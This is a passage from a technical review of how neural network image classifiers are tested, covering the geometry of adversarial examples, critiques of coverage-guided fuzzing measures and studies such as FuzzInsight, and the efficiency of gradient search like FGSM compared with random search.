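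Suppose the network fails when a weighted sum of the changes, w₁u₁ + … + w_d u_d, exceeds the margin, and each change uᵢ lies between −ε and ε. In the worst case, every change has size ε and the same sign as its weight, so the sum reaches ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). If the changes are instead drawn independently and uniformly from that range, the terms mostly cancel. Each uᵢ then has variance ε²/3, so the typical size of the sum is ε√((w₁² + … + w_d²)/3). If all the weights are equal, the worst case exceeds the typical size by a factor of √(3d), which is about 48 for an MNIST digit and 672 for a VGGNet16 photograph.

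If the weights are equal and the network fails when the sum exceeds half its worst-case value, a quarter of all samples fail with one input and 2.5% fail with five. For larger d, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent bounded variables, gives a failure probability p ≤ e^(−d/8), which is below 10⁻⁴² for d = 784.

If a single pixel has all the weight, a quarter of the samples fail again, even in an image with 150,528 values, because the other changes don't affect the sum. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, proved the general result. Up to constants, the box in which a fixed small share of random samples fail is wider than the smallest box that contains any failure by a factor of (|w₁| + … + |w_d|)/√(w₁² + … + w_d²). This factor is 1 when only one input matters, √d when all matter equally, and close to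 0.80√d for a boundary facing in a random direction. The paper also extends the result to networks whose boundaries are nearly flat close to the image.

### Searching in a random subspace

A tester might pick m directions at random and look for the smallest label-changing step that combines only those. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, call this semi-random noise. It falls between a step in one random direction (m = 1) and a search over all directions (m = d, the input dimension).

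Let r* be the smallest change of any kind that switches the label, and r_S the smallest one within a random m-dimensional subspace S. For classifiers with flat boundaries, their theorem states that, with high probability:

√ζ₁ × √(d/m) × ‖r*‖ ≤ ‖r_S‖ ≤ √ζ₂ × √(d/m) × ‖r*‖

The bars denote Euclidean length. The constants ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend on m and on the probability chosen, but not on d. For m of 250 or more, both are close to 1, so the true distance is within about 15% of √(d/m) times the shortest distance. The range is much wider for m = 1.

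The proof depends on how much of the unit vector pointing towards the boundary lies in a random m-dimensional subspace. The squares of the vector's d components average 1/d, so its projection onto the subspace has length about √(m/d). A unit step in the subspace therefore brings the input at most about √(m/d) units closer to the boundary, and reaching the boundary takes a step about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one in the full space.

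Because of the square root, searching a subspace with 1% of the directions requires a step only ten times the shortest one. For a photograph with 150,528 values, a single random direction requires a step about 388 times the shortest, and searching ten random directions together reduces this to about 123 times.

The theorem covers curved boundaries only if their curvature is limited. At every point of the boundary between the two labels, and on both sides, the largest ball that touches the boundary without crossing it must have a radius at least 5d/m times the distance to the nearest failure. That is 500 times the distance if m is 1% of d, and more than 750,000 times for a single random direction on the photograph. Fawzi and colleagues considered this curvature too difficult to estimate in so many dimensions. They looked at two-dimensional slices from three networks, where the boundaries were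 nearly flat except where several labels met.

They compared the formula with the steps that a search needed on 1,000 images for each of four trained classifiers, and the two agreed well. Even at the smallest subspaces tested, with 1% of the directions, the average step was only 4% to 10% longer than predicted. These figures support the theorem for searches that optimise within the subspace, but they don't cover the wholly random case, m = 1.

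An undirected fuzzer gains nothing by first choosing a random subspace. A random point on a sphere in a randomly chosen subspace is a random point on the full sphere, so on average it is equally likely to cause a failure. The advantage comes from searching within the subspace for the best direction, or from choosing directions related to the failure.

### Susceptible inputs that random tests miss

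Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, drew out what this means for testing. Their first theorem concerns an image at distance ε from a flat boundary and samples drawn uniformly from a ball of radius δ around it, where δ is at least ε. (Here ε is a Euclidean distance, not the limit on a single pixel.) The chance that one sample gets a different label is at most:

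½ × (1 − ε²/δ²)^(d/2)

With δ = 2ε this is ½ × (3/4)^(d/2), which falls at the same exponential rate as the spherical cap. If δ/ε stays fixed, the expected number of samples needed to find one failure therefore grows exponentially with d, however close the image is to the boundary.

A second model explains how a network can be both accurate and fragile. Sutton and colleagues let two classes of data fill two balls of radius 1, with centres 2ε apart, and classify each point by the plane halfway between them. When ε is 0.05, the balls overlap almost completely in three dimensions, and the classifier would do little better than guessing. But in high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any plane through its centre. If the data fill the balls evenly, the error rate is at most about 1% in 3,072 dimensions and below two in a million in 10,000. Nearly every point also lies within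 a distance only slightly greater than ε of the boundary. A small push in the right direction therefore changes the label of almost any input, but a random push of the same fixed size becomes less likely to do so as the number of dimensions grows.

This result requires a gap between typical data points and the boundary that doesn't shrink as d grows. Sutton and colleagues also studied two half-balls that touch along their flat faces. In that case, typical points lie about 1/√d from the boundary, and the component of a random step toward the boundary shrinks at the same rate. The chance of a label change therefore doesn't fall to zero as d grows, so random tests can find the problem.

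Their experiments used small networks, each trained to tell two classes apart, and two pretrained networks for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each correctly classified image, they looked for a failure along the gradient and recorded its distance. They then tried 2,000 random changes drawn from balls with radii up to two, five or ten times that distance. The table gives the results on test images. For the first three data sets, the figures are medians over several pairs of classes, and the ImageNet figures are for the ResNet50 network.

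| | Fashion MNIST | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input dimension | 784 | 2,700 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Images with a failure along the gradient | 53.0% | 77.0% | 90.0% | 94.2% |
| Of these, hit by random changes, twice the size | 0.09% | 0.36% | 0.17% | not tested |
| Five times the size | 13.4% | 5.1% | 2.6% | not tested |
| Ten times the size | 57.4% | 36.1% | 40.6% | 2.5% |

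When the search region was twice the original size, 2,000 random tests missed nearly every susceptible image. The hits in regions five and ten times the original size wouldn't disprove a specification with the original radius, because in high dimensions almost all samples from a ball lie near its surface, well outside the smaller region.

But random changes did far better than the flat-boundary theorem suggests. For CIFAR-10, with changes ten times as large as the measured ε, the theorem limits the chance per sample to about 10⁻⁷, so 2,000 samples should expose at most 0.02% of the images. They exposed 41%. One likely cause is that Sutton and colleagues measured ε by searching in a single gradient direction, which gives only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest failure. If the true distance were 60% of the measured one, 2,000 samples would have a better than even chance of finding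 a failure at this size. Curved boundaries could also contribute. The experiments confirm that random search is inefficient near the boundary, but the theorem's exact probabilities poorly predict what it will find in a trained network.

### Failure volume and effective dimension

The value of p depends on the shape of the failure region as well as the distance to the nearest failure. Suppose a network labels an image correctly within distance r and wrongly everywhere beyond it. The nearest failure is as far away as in the spherical-cap example, but every sample on the sphere of radius 2r fails. If the tester samples the whole ball of radius 2r, the share that passes is 2⁻ᵈ, so random search gets easier as the dimension rises. In the spherical-cap example, p declines exponentially because the boundary is flat, which leaves most directions safe.

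More labels don't by themselves make random search much more likely to succeed. A network with 1,000 labels could have 999 flat boundaries around an image, each at distance r or more. Their caps together cover at most 999 times the share of one cap, so a share of 3 × 10⁻⁵¹ rises to at most about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁸.

The number of directions that the test varies matters more than the number of pixels. Suppose a failure requires ten particular pixels each to lie in the top tenth of its allowed range. The probability p that a random input triggers the failure is 10⁻¹⁰, whether the image has ten pixels or a million. If those ten pixels always move together, the group has an effective dimension of one and p is one tenth. A test that varies only the brightness and angle of a photograph has an effective dimension of two. A grid of 100 settings for each takes 10,000 runs, even though every run changes most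 of the pixels.

In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) enlarged MNIST images by replacing every pixel with a block of b by b identical pixels, so that b = 2 turns 784 pixels into 3,136. They proved that changes of Euclidean size ε can fool every possible classifier on a given share of the original digits if and only if changes of size bε can do so on the same share of the enlarged digits. The factor b arises only because the same change now appears in b² copies of each pixel. The change per pixel stays the same, so the extra pixels do not affect the robustness of the best possible classifier.

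Enlarging the digits may still make random fuzzing harder. In the earlier box example with equal weights, suppose the network first averages each block. If the fuzzer changes the four copies of each pixel together, the effective dimension is still 784 and the limit on p is still e⁻⁹⁸, about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. If it changes all 3,136 pixels independently, the limit drops to e⁻³⁹², about 10⁻¹⁷⁰, because the random changes within each block partly cancel.

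Shafahi and colleagues found that ordinarily trained networks were much easier to fool on enlarged digits. They then used adversarial training, which adds failing images found by gradient search to the training data. With this training, the Euclidean change needed to fool a network doubled each time the image width doubled, as the theorem predicts. So the first networks were weak because of how they were trained, not because the extra pixels imposed a limit. In another comparison, classifiers for CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values per image, were far easier to fool than classifiers for MNIST digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the photographs being more complex. That is plausible, but the two tasks also differ in how well networks learn them.

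### Concentration of measure

These results rely on concentration of measure, a geometric property of many high-dimensional spaces in which almost all of the volume lies within a short distance of any set that fills half of the space. On an ordinary sphere of radius 1, the points in one hemisphere or within 0.1 of it make up 55% of the surface. On a sphere in 784 dimensions, they make up at least 98.7%, according to a bound that Shafahi and colleagues use.

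This helps explain why failures can be close to nearly every input, though it doesn't make them easy to hit. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied both effects in a task where they knew the correct answer for every input. Points lie on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and a network has to classify each point by its sphere. In 500 dimensions, they trained a ReLU network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on another 20 million. Gradient search restricted to the spheres still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

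Below 100 dimensions, the same search found no errors at all. This fits a role for dimension, although the search may have missed some.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to any classifier for this task. If a classifier errs on a fraction μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about z/√d, where d is the number of dimensions and a normally distributed variable has probability μ of landing more than z standard deviations above its mean. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, z is 2.33 and the distance is at most about 0.10. Doubling that distance would require an error rate below two in a million. Errors that fill a noticeable share of the volume must therefore lie close to most points, but errors that fill too little volume for 20 million samples to find can also lie close to most points.

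A simpler network in the same study has an ellipsoid as its decision boundary, with 500 adjustable coefficients. It makes no errors only if every coefficient lies in a known range. After training on a million points, it classified another 20 million random points correctly, although 325 of the coefficients were outside that range. For a typical input, the effects of the wrong coefficients average out. Gilmer and colleagues estimate the error rate at 10⁻²⁰ in the text and 10⁻¹¹ in a figure caption, and random testing on this scale would miss errors at either rate.

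These proofs depend on data spread evenly over a sphere. Shafahi and colleagues extended the argument to images in a box, but their guarantee weakens as the images of a class become concentrated in a smaller part of the box. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) raises a related objection. Most points in a high-dimensional region lie near its edge, but this doesn't apply to natural images if they all lie near the centre.

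Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, checked this assumption on photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated pictures. They estimated the volume that each class occupies and found that it shrinks at least exponentially as the resolution rises. With these estimates, the guarantee of Shafahi and colleagues gave a probability below zero, so it guaranteed nothing. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) likewise concludes from real data sets that concentration can't be the only reason classifiers have adversarial examples.

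Networks still became more fragile at higher resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks, each at a single resolution, on versions of the same pictures ranging from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. For the most robust network at each size, they measured the mean squared change per pixel value that gradient search needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. From the smallest size to the largest, the required change fell about sixfold for the food pictures and more than twentyfold for the AI-generated ones.

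The number of pixels rose 39-fold over the same range. If the nearest failure had stayed at the same Euclidean distance, the smallest mean squared change that causes a failure would have fallen 39-fold. If the larger pictures had only repeated pixels, as in the enlarged digits, it would not have fallen at all. The trained networks fell between these two cases, because the squared Euclidean distance to the nearest failure grew, but by less than the number of pixels. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the data or the design of the networks is responsible.

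### Flat boundaries in trained networks

The steepest declines above assume a flat boundary, and trained networks fit that assumption better than the assumption of evenly spread data. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested the flatness assumption in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They used Gaussian noise, which adds to each pixel an independent random value drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the boundary is flat and a fraction μ of the noisy copies fail, the nearest failure lies at distance zσ from the original image, where z again depends only on μ. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, that distance is 0.23. The noisy copies lie about σ√d from the original, which is 0.17 in three dimensions and 5.54 in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. For CIFAR-10, the nearest failure is therefore more than 20 times closer to the original than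 a typical noisy copy is.

For several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which 1% of an image's noisy copies failed, then used gradient search to look for the failure nearest to that image. Most results lay close to the line the formula predicts. An adversarially trained network deviated most, with failures further away than predicted. Gradient search can miss the nearest failure, so the measured distances are upper limits on the true ones.

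One of their examples shows how far a single image can deviate from this pattern. They added noise to copies of a panda photograph, moving them a typical distance of 31.4, and the network labelled 0.1% of the copies "miniature poodle". A flat boundary would put the nearest poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and gradient search found one at 0.189. But it also found an image labelled "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024, so the rate of one kind of error in noise can't be used to work out how close the nearest error of every kind is.

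The formula also shows that the chance of finding a failure by random search depends heavily on the size of the region. In the CIFAR-10 case, 1% of noisy copies fail at σ = 0.1 and the nearest failure lies at 0.23. A specification might allow each pixel value to change by up to 8/255, or 0.031. If the boundary depends about equally on all the values, changing each by 0.0042 in the right direction is enough to cross it, so the box of allowed inputs contains failures well inside its limits. But uniform random changes within the box have a standard deviation of only 0.018 per value, which puts the boundary almost 13 standard deviations away. Reducing the noise from 0.1 to 0.018 therefore lowers the chance of failure per test from 1% to below 10⁻³⁷.

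## Independent studies of whether coverage leads to failures

The calculations for random search assume that the tester learns nothing from earlier results. A coverage-guided fuzzer uses earlier results to choose its seeds, so it might reach a rare failure in several small steps, whereas random search would have to hit it in one. This can work on a neural network only if new neuron behaviour tends to lead towards failures. Since 2019, several research groups have tested whether it does.

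### How the coverage measures work

Let N be the number of neurons in the network. Neuron coverage is:

(neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t on at least one test) / N

Measured neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold t. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, measured it on unaltered test images for eight networks, after rescaling each layer's outputs to run from 0 to 1. Average coverage was 86% with t = 0 and 1.2% with t = 0.75.

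Two finer measures start from the lowest and highest output that each neuron produced on the training data. For k-multisection coverage, the tester cuts each neuron's range into k equal sections and computes:

(sections that at least one test reaches, over all neurons) / (k × N)

Boundary coverage looks outside the range:

(neurons that some test pushes above their range + neurons that some test pushes below it) / 2N

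A ReLU neuron can't output less than zero, so one that output zero in training can never go below its training range. If all neurons are like this, boundary coverage can't exceed 50%, because it counts both sides of each neuron's range. Strong neuron activation coverage avoids this limit by counting only the upper side and dividing by the number of neurons.

Surprise coverage asks how unlike the training data an input is. Let a(x) be the list of neuron outputs that input x produces in one chosen layer. Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026), in *FuzzInsight*, use three versions of the surprise score s(x):

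- Likelihood-based: s(x) = −log f(a(x)), where f is the estimated density of the training data's outputs around that point.
- Distance-based: s(x) = ‖a(x) − a(y)‖ / ‖a(y) − a(z)‖, where y is the nearest training input with the same predicted label as x, and z is the nearest training input to y with a different label.
- Mahalanobis: s(x) = (a(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a(x) − μ), where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the training outputs for the predicted label. A deviation counts for more in directions where that class varies little.

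The tester then divides the range of scores from 0 to some upper limit into k buckets, and surprise coverage is the share of buckets that the tests reach. A simpler related metric, latent space class dispersion, is the average distance between a(x) and the mean of a over the training inputs in x's true class.

Other measures are based on several neurons at once. Top-k neuron coverage is the share of neurons that were among the k most active in their layer on at least one test. Sign-sign coverage, which *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021) describes for the testing tool DeepConcolic, tracks combinations of active and inactive neurons in successive layers. Path measures track such combinations through the whole network.

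### Full coverage with a failure left over

Suppose training had left the two-pixel network with one slightly wrong weight:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the score for "left"
- h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 0.8x₁), the score for "right"

Both outputs range from 0 to 1 on the training data. With t = 0 and k = 2, so that each neuron has a lower and an upper half to cover, three tests give:

| Test image | h₁ | h₂ | Label | Neuron coverage so far | k-multisection coverage so far |
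|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.20 | 0 | left, correct | 1/2 | 2/4 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.80 | 0 | left, correct | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0 | 0.82 | right, correct | 2/2 | 4/4 |

Both measures are now at 100% and every test has passed. But the image (0.50, 0.48) has outputs of 0.02 and 0.08, so the network labels it "right" even though its left side is brighter. The same error occurs whenever x₂ lies between 0.9x₁ and x₁, which is true of 5% of possible images.

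Smaller sections don't help. Images with one black pixel, such as (0.37, 0) or (0, 0.37), can take either neuron through its whole range, so they can bring k-multisection coverage to 100% for any k, yet the network labels all of them correctly. The errors occur only when both neurons are active at once, and k-multisection coverage is measured for each neuron separately. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) likewise reports misbehaviour found after neuron coverage had reached 100%.

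A measure could instead count combinations of active and inactive neurons, but the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, such combinations. Many of these can't occur, but the rest are probably still far too many to test. *NPC* (2022), which proposes a measure based on paths of influential neurons, describes a general dilemma in which coarse measures miss some of a network's decision logic and fine ones need a huge number of inputs.

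### The critical studies, 2019 to 2022

The first well-known objection came in a short paper by Li, Ma, Xu and Cao, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019). Coverage measures divide a network's behaviour into cells, and Li and colleagues found adversarial examples throughout these cells but very few natural images. If nearly every cell contains failures, a search aimed at failures will find them whichever cells it visits. They therefore attributed the earlier tools' success to aiming at failures, not to coverage. In test sets of natural images, they found no correlation between coverage and the number of misclassified images. They called the work preliminary.

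Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) ran a much larger experiment in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained 25 image classifiers on MNIST or CIFAR-10 and retrained each one three times, adding adversarial examples from a different gradient-based attack each time, for a total of 100 networks. They compared coverage on the standard test images with robustness using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of networks that the two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

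The correlation τ between neuron coverage and the CLEVER score, an estimate of how far an input must move before its label changes, was between −0.16 and −0.29. This means the network with higher coverage was less robust in roughly 58% to 65% of pairs. Only strong neuron activation coverage correlated positively with robustness, and that correlation was weak and appeared only on CIFAR-10. Retraining on images that raised coverage more did not produce larger gains in robustness.

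This is weaker evidence against fuzzing than it may seem. Dong and colleagues mostly compared different networks on the same test images, whereas a fuzzer uses coverage to compare different tests on the same network. A measure that is useless for ranking networks could still work well for choosing the next test.

Harel-Canada and colleagues came closer to that question. They took two standard gradient attacks and added a term that rewards evenly spread neuron outputs, which tends to raise neuron coverage. By changing the weight of this term, the network and other settings, they produced 2,095 test sets of 100 images each. They checked whether higher coverage went with three qualities that a tester would want:

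| Desired quality | Strong positive correlations with neuron coverage | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| More failures | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| More natural images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Predictions spread evenly over the labels | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The attacks succeeded on 65% of images when the coverage term had no weight, 53% when its weight was 1 and 35% when it was 100,000. The two strong correlations between coverage and failures both came from the same ten-layer digit classifier under one of the two attacks. Under the other attack, that network's correlations at the same thresholds were slightly negative.

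Harel-Canada and colleagues showed how a search can raise coverage without testing the network more thoroughly. They altered 300 images of digits, 30 of each digit, to increase coverage. Coverage rose by about 40%, but the network then labelled 45% of the images "8", a digit whose images activate more neurons than those of most other digits. They also ran the public versions of DeepXplore and DeepTest, a similar tool for driving networks. Many of the resulting road scenes were completely white but were still labelled with their original steering angles as the correct answer.

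Harel-Canada and colleagues report a lack of correlation, but they don't claim that neuron coverage is useless. They generated every test set with a gradient attack, and adding a second goal to an attack that already works can easily make it worse. Their experiment is therefore evidence against adding neuron coverage to gradient search, but it didn't test whether coverage improves undirected mutation, which is what TensorFuzz uses it for.

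Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, moved to a more realistic task, finding people in photographs of crowds. They altered images by changing brightness, contrast, sharpness and position, or with an adversarial attack. An altered image counted as a bug if the detector's accuracy score on it fell to 60% or less of the score on the original, or 30% or less in a stricter version. In some runs, the image also had to raise coverage. They then retrained the detector on the bugs and measured how much its score improved relative to the original detector:

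| Bugs used in retraining | Gain on adversarial images, coverage required | Gain on adversarial images, coverage ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image changes | 60.3% | 63.5% |
| Adversarial attack | 63.5% | 67.2% |

Ignoring coverage gave slightly better results, but the difference is too small to mean much. Each figure in the last column averages only two detectors, which improved by 58% and 69% in the first row. The results provide no evidence that requiring higher coverage helped.

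### Finer measures and their critics

Supporters of coverage mostly responded by designing better measures. In their 2025 survey, Guo and colleagues link a dip in publications in 2021 to the criticism and report a recovery from 2022 as researchers proposed alternatives.

Surprise coverage has the best record among the measures the survey compares. In one study, Yan and colleagues built test sets of equal size with different shares of adversarial examples. Surprise coverage rose with that share, while measures based on individual neuron outputs did not. This is expected, because adversarial examples often produce unusual neuron outputs. It doesn't show that steering a fuzzer towards surprise finds more failures than random mutation. Surprise coverage was poor at detecting whether a test set included many classes, and neuron and k-multisection coverage were better at it.

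NeuraL Coverage (NLC), which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats a layer as a whole. It uses a covariance matrix of the variance of each neuron's output over the test set and the correlations between pairs of neurons. This captures neurons acting together, which k-multisection coverage misses, without listing every combination.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that NLC can fall when a test is added and can change with the order of the tests, neither of which should happen with a coverage measure. The faulty two-pixel network shows how adding a test can lower a score built on variance. On the three passing tests, the variance of h₁ is 0.116 and that of h₂ is 0.149. Adding the failing image (0.50, 0.48) lowers them to 0.105 and 0.119, because its outputs lie closer to the average. A fuzzer that kept only images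 that raised these variances would therefore not keep the failing image as a seed. Kim and colleagues also question the original evaluation of NLC because it relied on a presumed ranking of test sets by quality.

The survey reviewed 19 empirical studies and found weak links between structural coverage and robustness or fairness. It concludes that the effect of coverage guidance on test generation remains underexplored, and it recommends measures tied more closely to what the tester wants to find. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) similarly reports that many measures change little with a test set's variety or its ability to expose defects. Some researchers still treat coverage as the goal. Li, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, designed a search that aims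 for k-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage together.

### FuzzInsight: 84 ways to configure a fuzzer

Vekariya and colleagues compared 84 fuzzer configurations, combining seven coverage measures, three rules for choosing seeds and four image data sets: MNIST digits, house numbers (SVHN), German traffic signs and CIFAR-100. Each configuration ran for 15,000 rounds. The fuzzer started from every test image that the network classified correctly and applied changes such as fog, rain, blur and altered brightness. It didn't strictly limit how far pixel values could move, so its failures don't necessarily disprove a box specification.

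The seed rule made a large difference to how many of the starting images led to at least one failure:

| Seed rule | How it chooses | Seeds that led to a failure |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFuzz | mostly from the newest inputs | 6.99% |
| DeepHunter | less often the more it has mutated an input | 64.61% |
| Equalized Sampling | skips an original image after about 100 mutations | 77.58% |

The researchers proposed Equalized Sampling themselves. Its lead over DeepHunter's rule nearly disappeared on house numbers (48.8% against 48.1%), and they suggest this is because many of those seeds fail to produce new coverage. The number of seeds may also contribute. There were 24,166, so if each round picks one, 15,000 rounds can reach at most 62% of them.

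Running time depended mainly on the coverage measure. The table shows the average time per run over the four data sets for five of the seven measures. It also shows the coverage of the failing images from CIFAR-100.

| Measure guiding the fuzzer | Average time | Neuron coverage reached | k-multisection coverage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class dispersion | 2 h 8 min | 66.2% | 79.8% |
| Likelihood-based surprise | 2 h 28 min | 65.6% | 78.9% |
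| Mahalanobis surprise | 2 h 32 min | 62.4% | 75.4% |
| Neuron coverage | 18 h 35 min | 63.1% | 74.9% |
| k-multisection coverage | 52 h 29 min | 63.7% | 75.8% |

The k-multisection runs were slow because the fuzzer had to check 1,500 sections for every neuron. On CIFAR-100 alone they took six and a half days, compared with 126 minutes for class dispersion.

Vekariya and colleagues conclude that the measures differ only modestly in effectiveness, so testers should choose one that takes little compute. Their figures also raise doubt about whether the guidance works as intended. A fuzzer should do well on the measure that guides it, but fuzzing for neuron coverage produced the lowest neuron coverage of all seven measures on two data sets and the second lowest on the other two. The comparison is imperfect because it counts only failing images, and some runs may have found more of them than others.

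Class dispersion takes the least compute of the measures, and its results may also come from something other than exploration. The fuzzer keeps a mutated image if its neuron outputs lie further from the average of its true class than those of the image it came from. Moving away from the true class is close to searching directly for a wrong label, which fits the explanation Li, Ma, Xu and Cao gave in 2019.

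All 84 configurations used coverage guidance. None kept mutated images at random, so the experiment can't show whether any of the seven measures was better than no guidance.

### Retraining on fuzzed images

In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya and colleagues retrained each network on failures found with one coverage measure and tested it on separate sets found with others, so it had not been trained on the exact test images. Retraining raised average accuracy on the fuzzed failures from 2.8% to 80.4%, but the retrained networks still misclassified nearly one in three on house numbers.

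However, the held-out images are closely related to the training images, because all the runs drew on the same seed photographs and the same kinds of change. On CIFAR-100, Equalized Sampling used up to 99% of the seeds, so a network may be trained on a foggy version of a photograph and then tested on a blurred version of the same one. A high score shows that the network has learned to handle these changes to these photographs, but it is little evidence of how the network would handle new photographs or other changes.

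Retraining can also create failures that testing on the old ones can't reveal, because the held-out images are all ones the original network misclassified. Suppose retraining changes the faulty weight in the two-pixel example from 0.8 to 1.2, so that h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 1.2x₁). Accuracy on the old failures rises from 0% to 100%, and the network still passes the three original tests. But when x₂ lies between x₁ and 1.2x₁, both scores are zero and the network no longer identifies the right side as brighter. This affects 8.3% of all images, compared with the 5% that failed before. The tester would have to search the retrained network again to find the new failures, preferably with a different method.

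Other research suggests this is a practical problem. According to Guo and colleagues' survey, Yang and colleagues found that retraining on failures from either a coverage-guided fuzzer or a gradient attack did not fix the failures from the other. Yuan and colleagues found that fine-tuning on generated failures could make networks more fragile.

The check for side effects has a similar weakness, because the fuzzer's seeds were the same original test images that Vekariya and colleagues treat as an independent benchmark. The retrained networks had therefore already seen altered copies of many of these images with the correct labels. Vekariya and colleagues report that accuracy on the original images fell by only 0.37 percentage points on average. The overlap could partly explain why accuracy rose by more than three points on CIFAR-100.

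### Why coverage means less for a network than for a program

In ordinary software, measuring coverage shows programmers which lines no test has run, and tests cannot reveal errors in those lines. High coverage is less informative, since a line can work for one value and fail for another. Harel-Canada and colleagues also cite evidence that code coverage may not correlate with the number of defects found.

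A neuron can be thoroughly tested even if it never activates and so counts as "uncovered". The network computes every neuron's output for every input, and a zero affects the answer as much as any other value. If a faulty weight kept h₂ at zero for every image, neuron coverage would never pass 50%, yet the first image with a brighter right side would expose the fault.

*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that a test set may achieve high coverage, activating most neurons, because it shares the training set's biases. If neither set contains a junction at night, the network may have no neurons that respond specifically to one, and no neuron coverage score would reveal the gap.

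Repairing a network also differs from repairing a program. A programmer can correct a faulty line and leave the rest alone, but retraining, as Dong and colleagues note, can produce a rather different network. The coverage and test results for the old network then don't carry over to the new one.

Finally, an input that gets past one of a program's early checks brings AFL closer to any bug behind that check. A classifier has no comparable sequence of checks, and an input that produces a new pattern of neuron outputs may be no closer to a wrong label than earlier inputs were. The NaN fault that TensorFuzz found may be an exception. If a calculation fails only at extreme values, inputs that push neurons beyond their usual range can bring the search closer to the fault, even while the network's outputs still look normal.

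## Experiments comparing random search with gradient search

The network's scores show whether a search is getting closer to a failure, which new neuron behaviour often does not. If the margin between the correct label's score and the next highest score falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the search has made progress, even though the network still labels the input correctly. Gradient search also uses derivatives to change every input value at once.

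### The cost of a gradient

The simplest way to measure a derivative is finite differences. The tester raises one input value slightly, runs the network again and divides the change in the margin by the change in that value. A full gradient takes one run for the original image and one more for every input value, or two per value if the tester also lowers each one for accuracy. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, put the number of runs for one gradient at 268,204 for Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier with 268,203 input values.

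Backpropagation computes all the derivatives with one forward run and one backward pass. In the two-pixel network at (0.6, 0.4), the margin is h₁ − h₂, and the forward run gives h₁ = 0.2 and h₂ = 0. The backward pass then works back from the margin. The first ReLU is active, so a small change in x₁ − x₂ changes the margin by the same amount. The second is inactive and contributes nothing. The derivatives are therefore +1 for the left pixel and −1 for the right.

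In a larger network, the backward pass goes through each layer once, however many inputs there are. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey, says a full gradient takes less than six times as much computation as running the function, and typically two to three times as much. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives a figure of about four to five times. This ratio has a limit that doesn't depend on the number of variables, which *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) calls the cheap gradient principle. The method needs more memory, because the computer has to store or recompute the values from the forward pass.

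### One gradient step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓJ)

J is the loss, a number that rises as the network's answer gets worse, and ∇ₓJ is the list of its derivatives with respect to the input values. The method uses only the sign of each derivative, so every value moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. For the image (0.6, 0.4) with ε = 0.11, the result is (0.49, 0.51). A single gradient computation finds this failing corner, which a set of 100 random tests misses two times in three.

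The difference is much larger with more pixels. Suppose a linear classifier takes grey images of 784 pixels, and changing any pixel by 0.1 changes the margin by 0.001, up or down. An image has a margin of 0.4, none of its pixels is close to black or white, and ε is 0.1. FGSM moves all 784 pixels in the harmful direction, so the margin falls by 0.784 to −0.384 and the classifier mislabels the image.

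Independent random changes mostly cancel, as in the earlier box example. Hoeffding's inequality shows that the chance that a random test finds a failure is below 10⁻⁴⁴. The same bound holds if the tester samples only the corners of the box.

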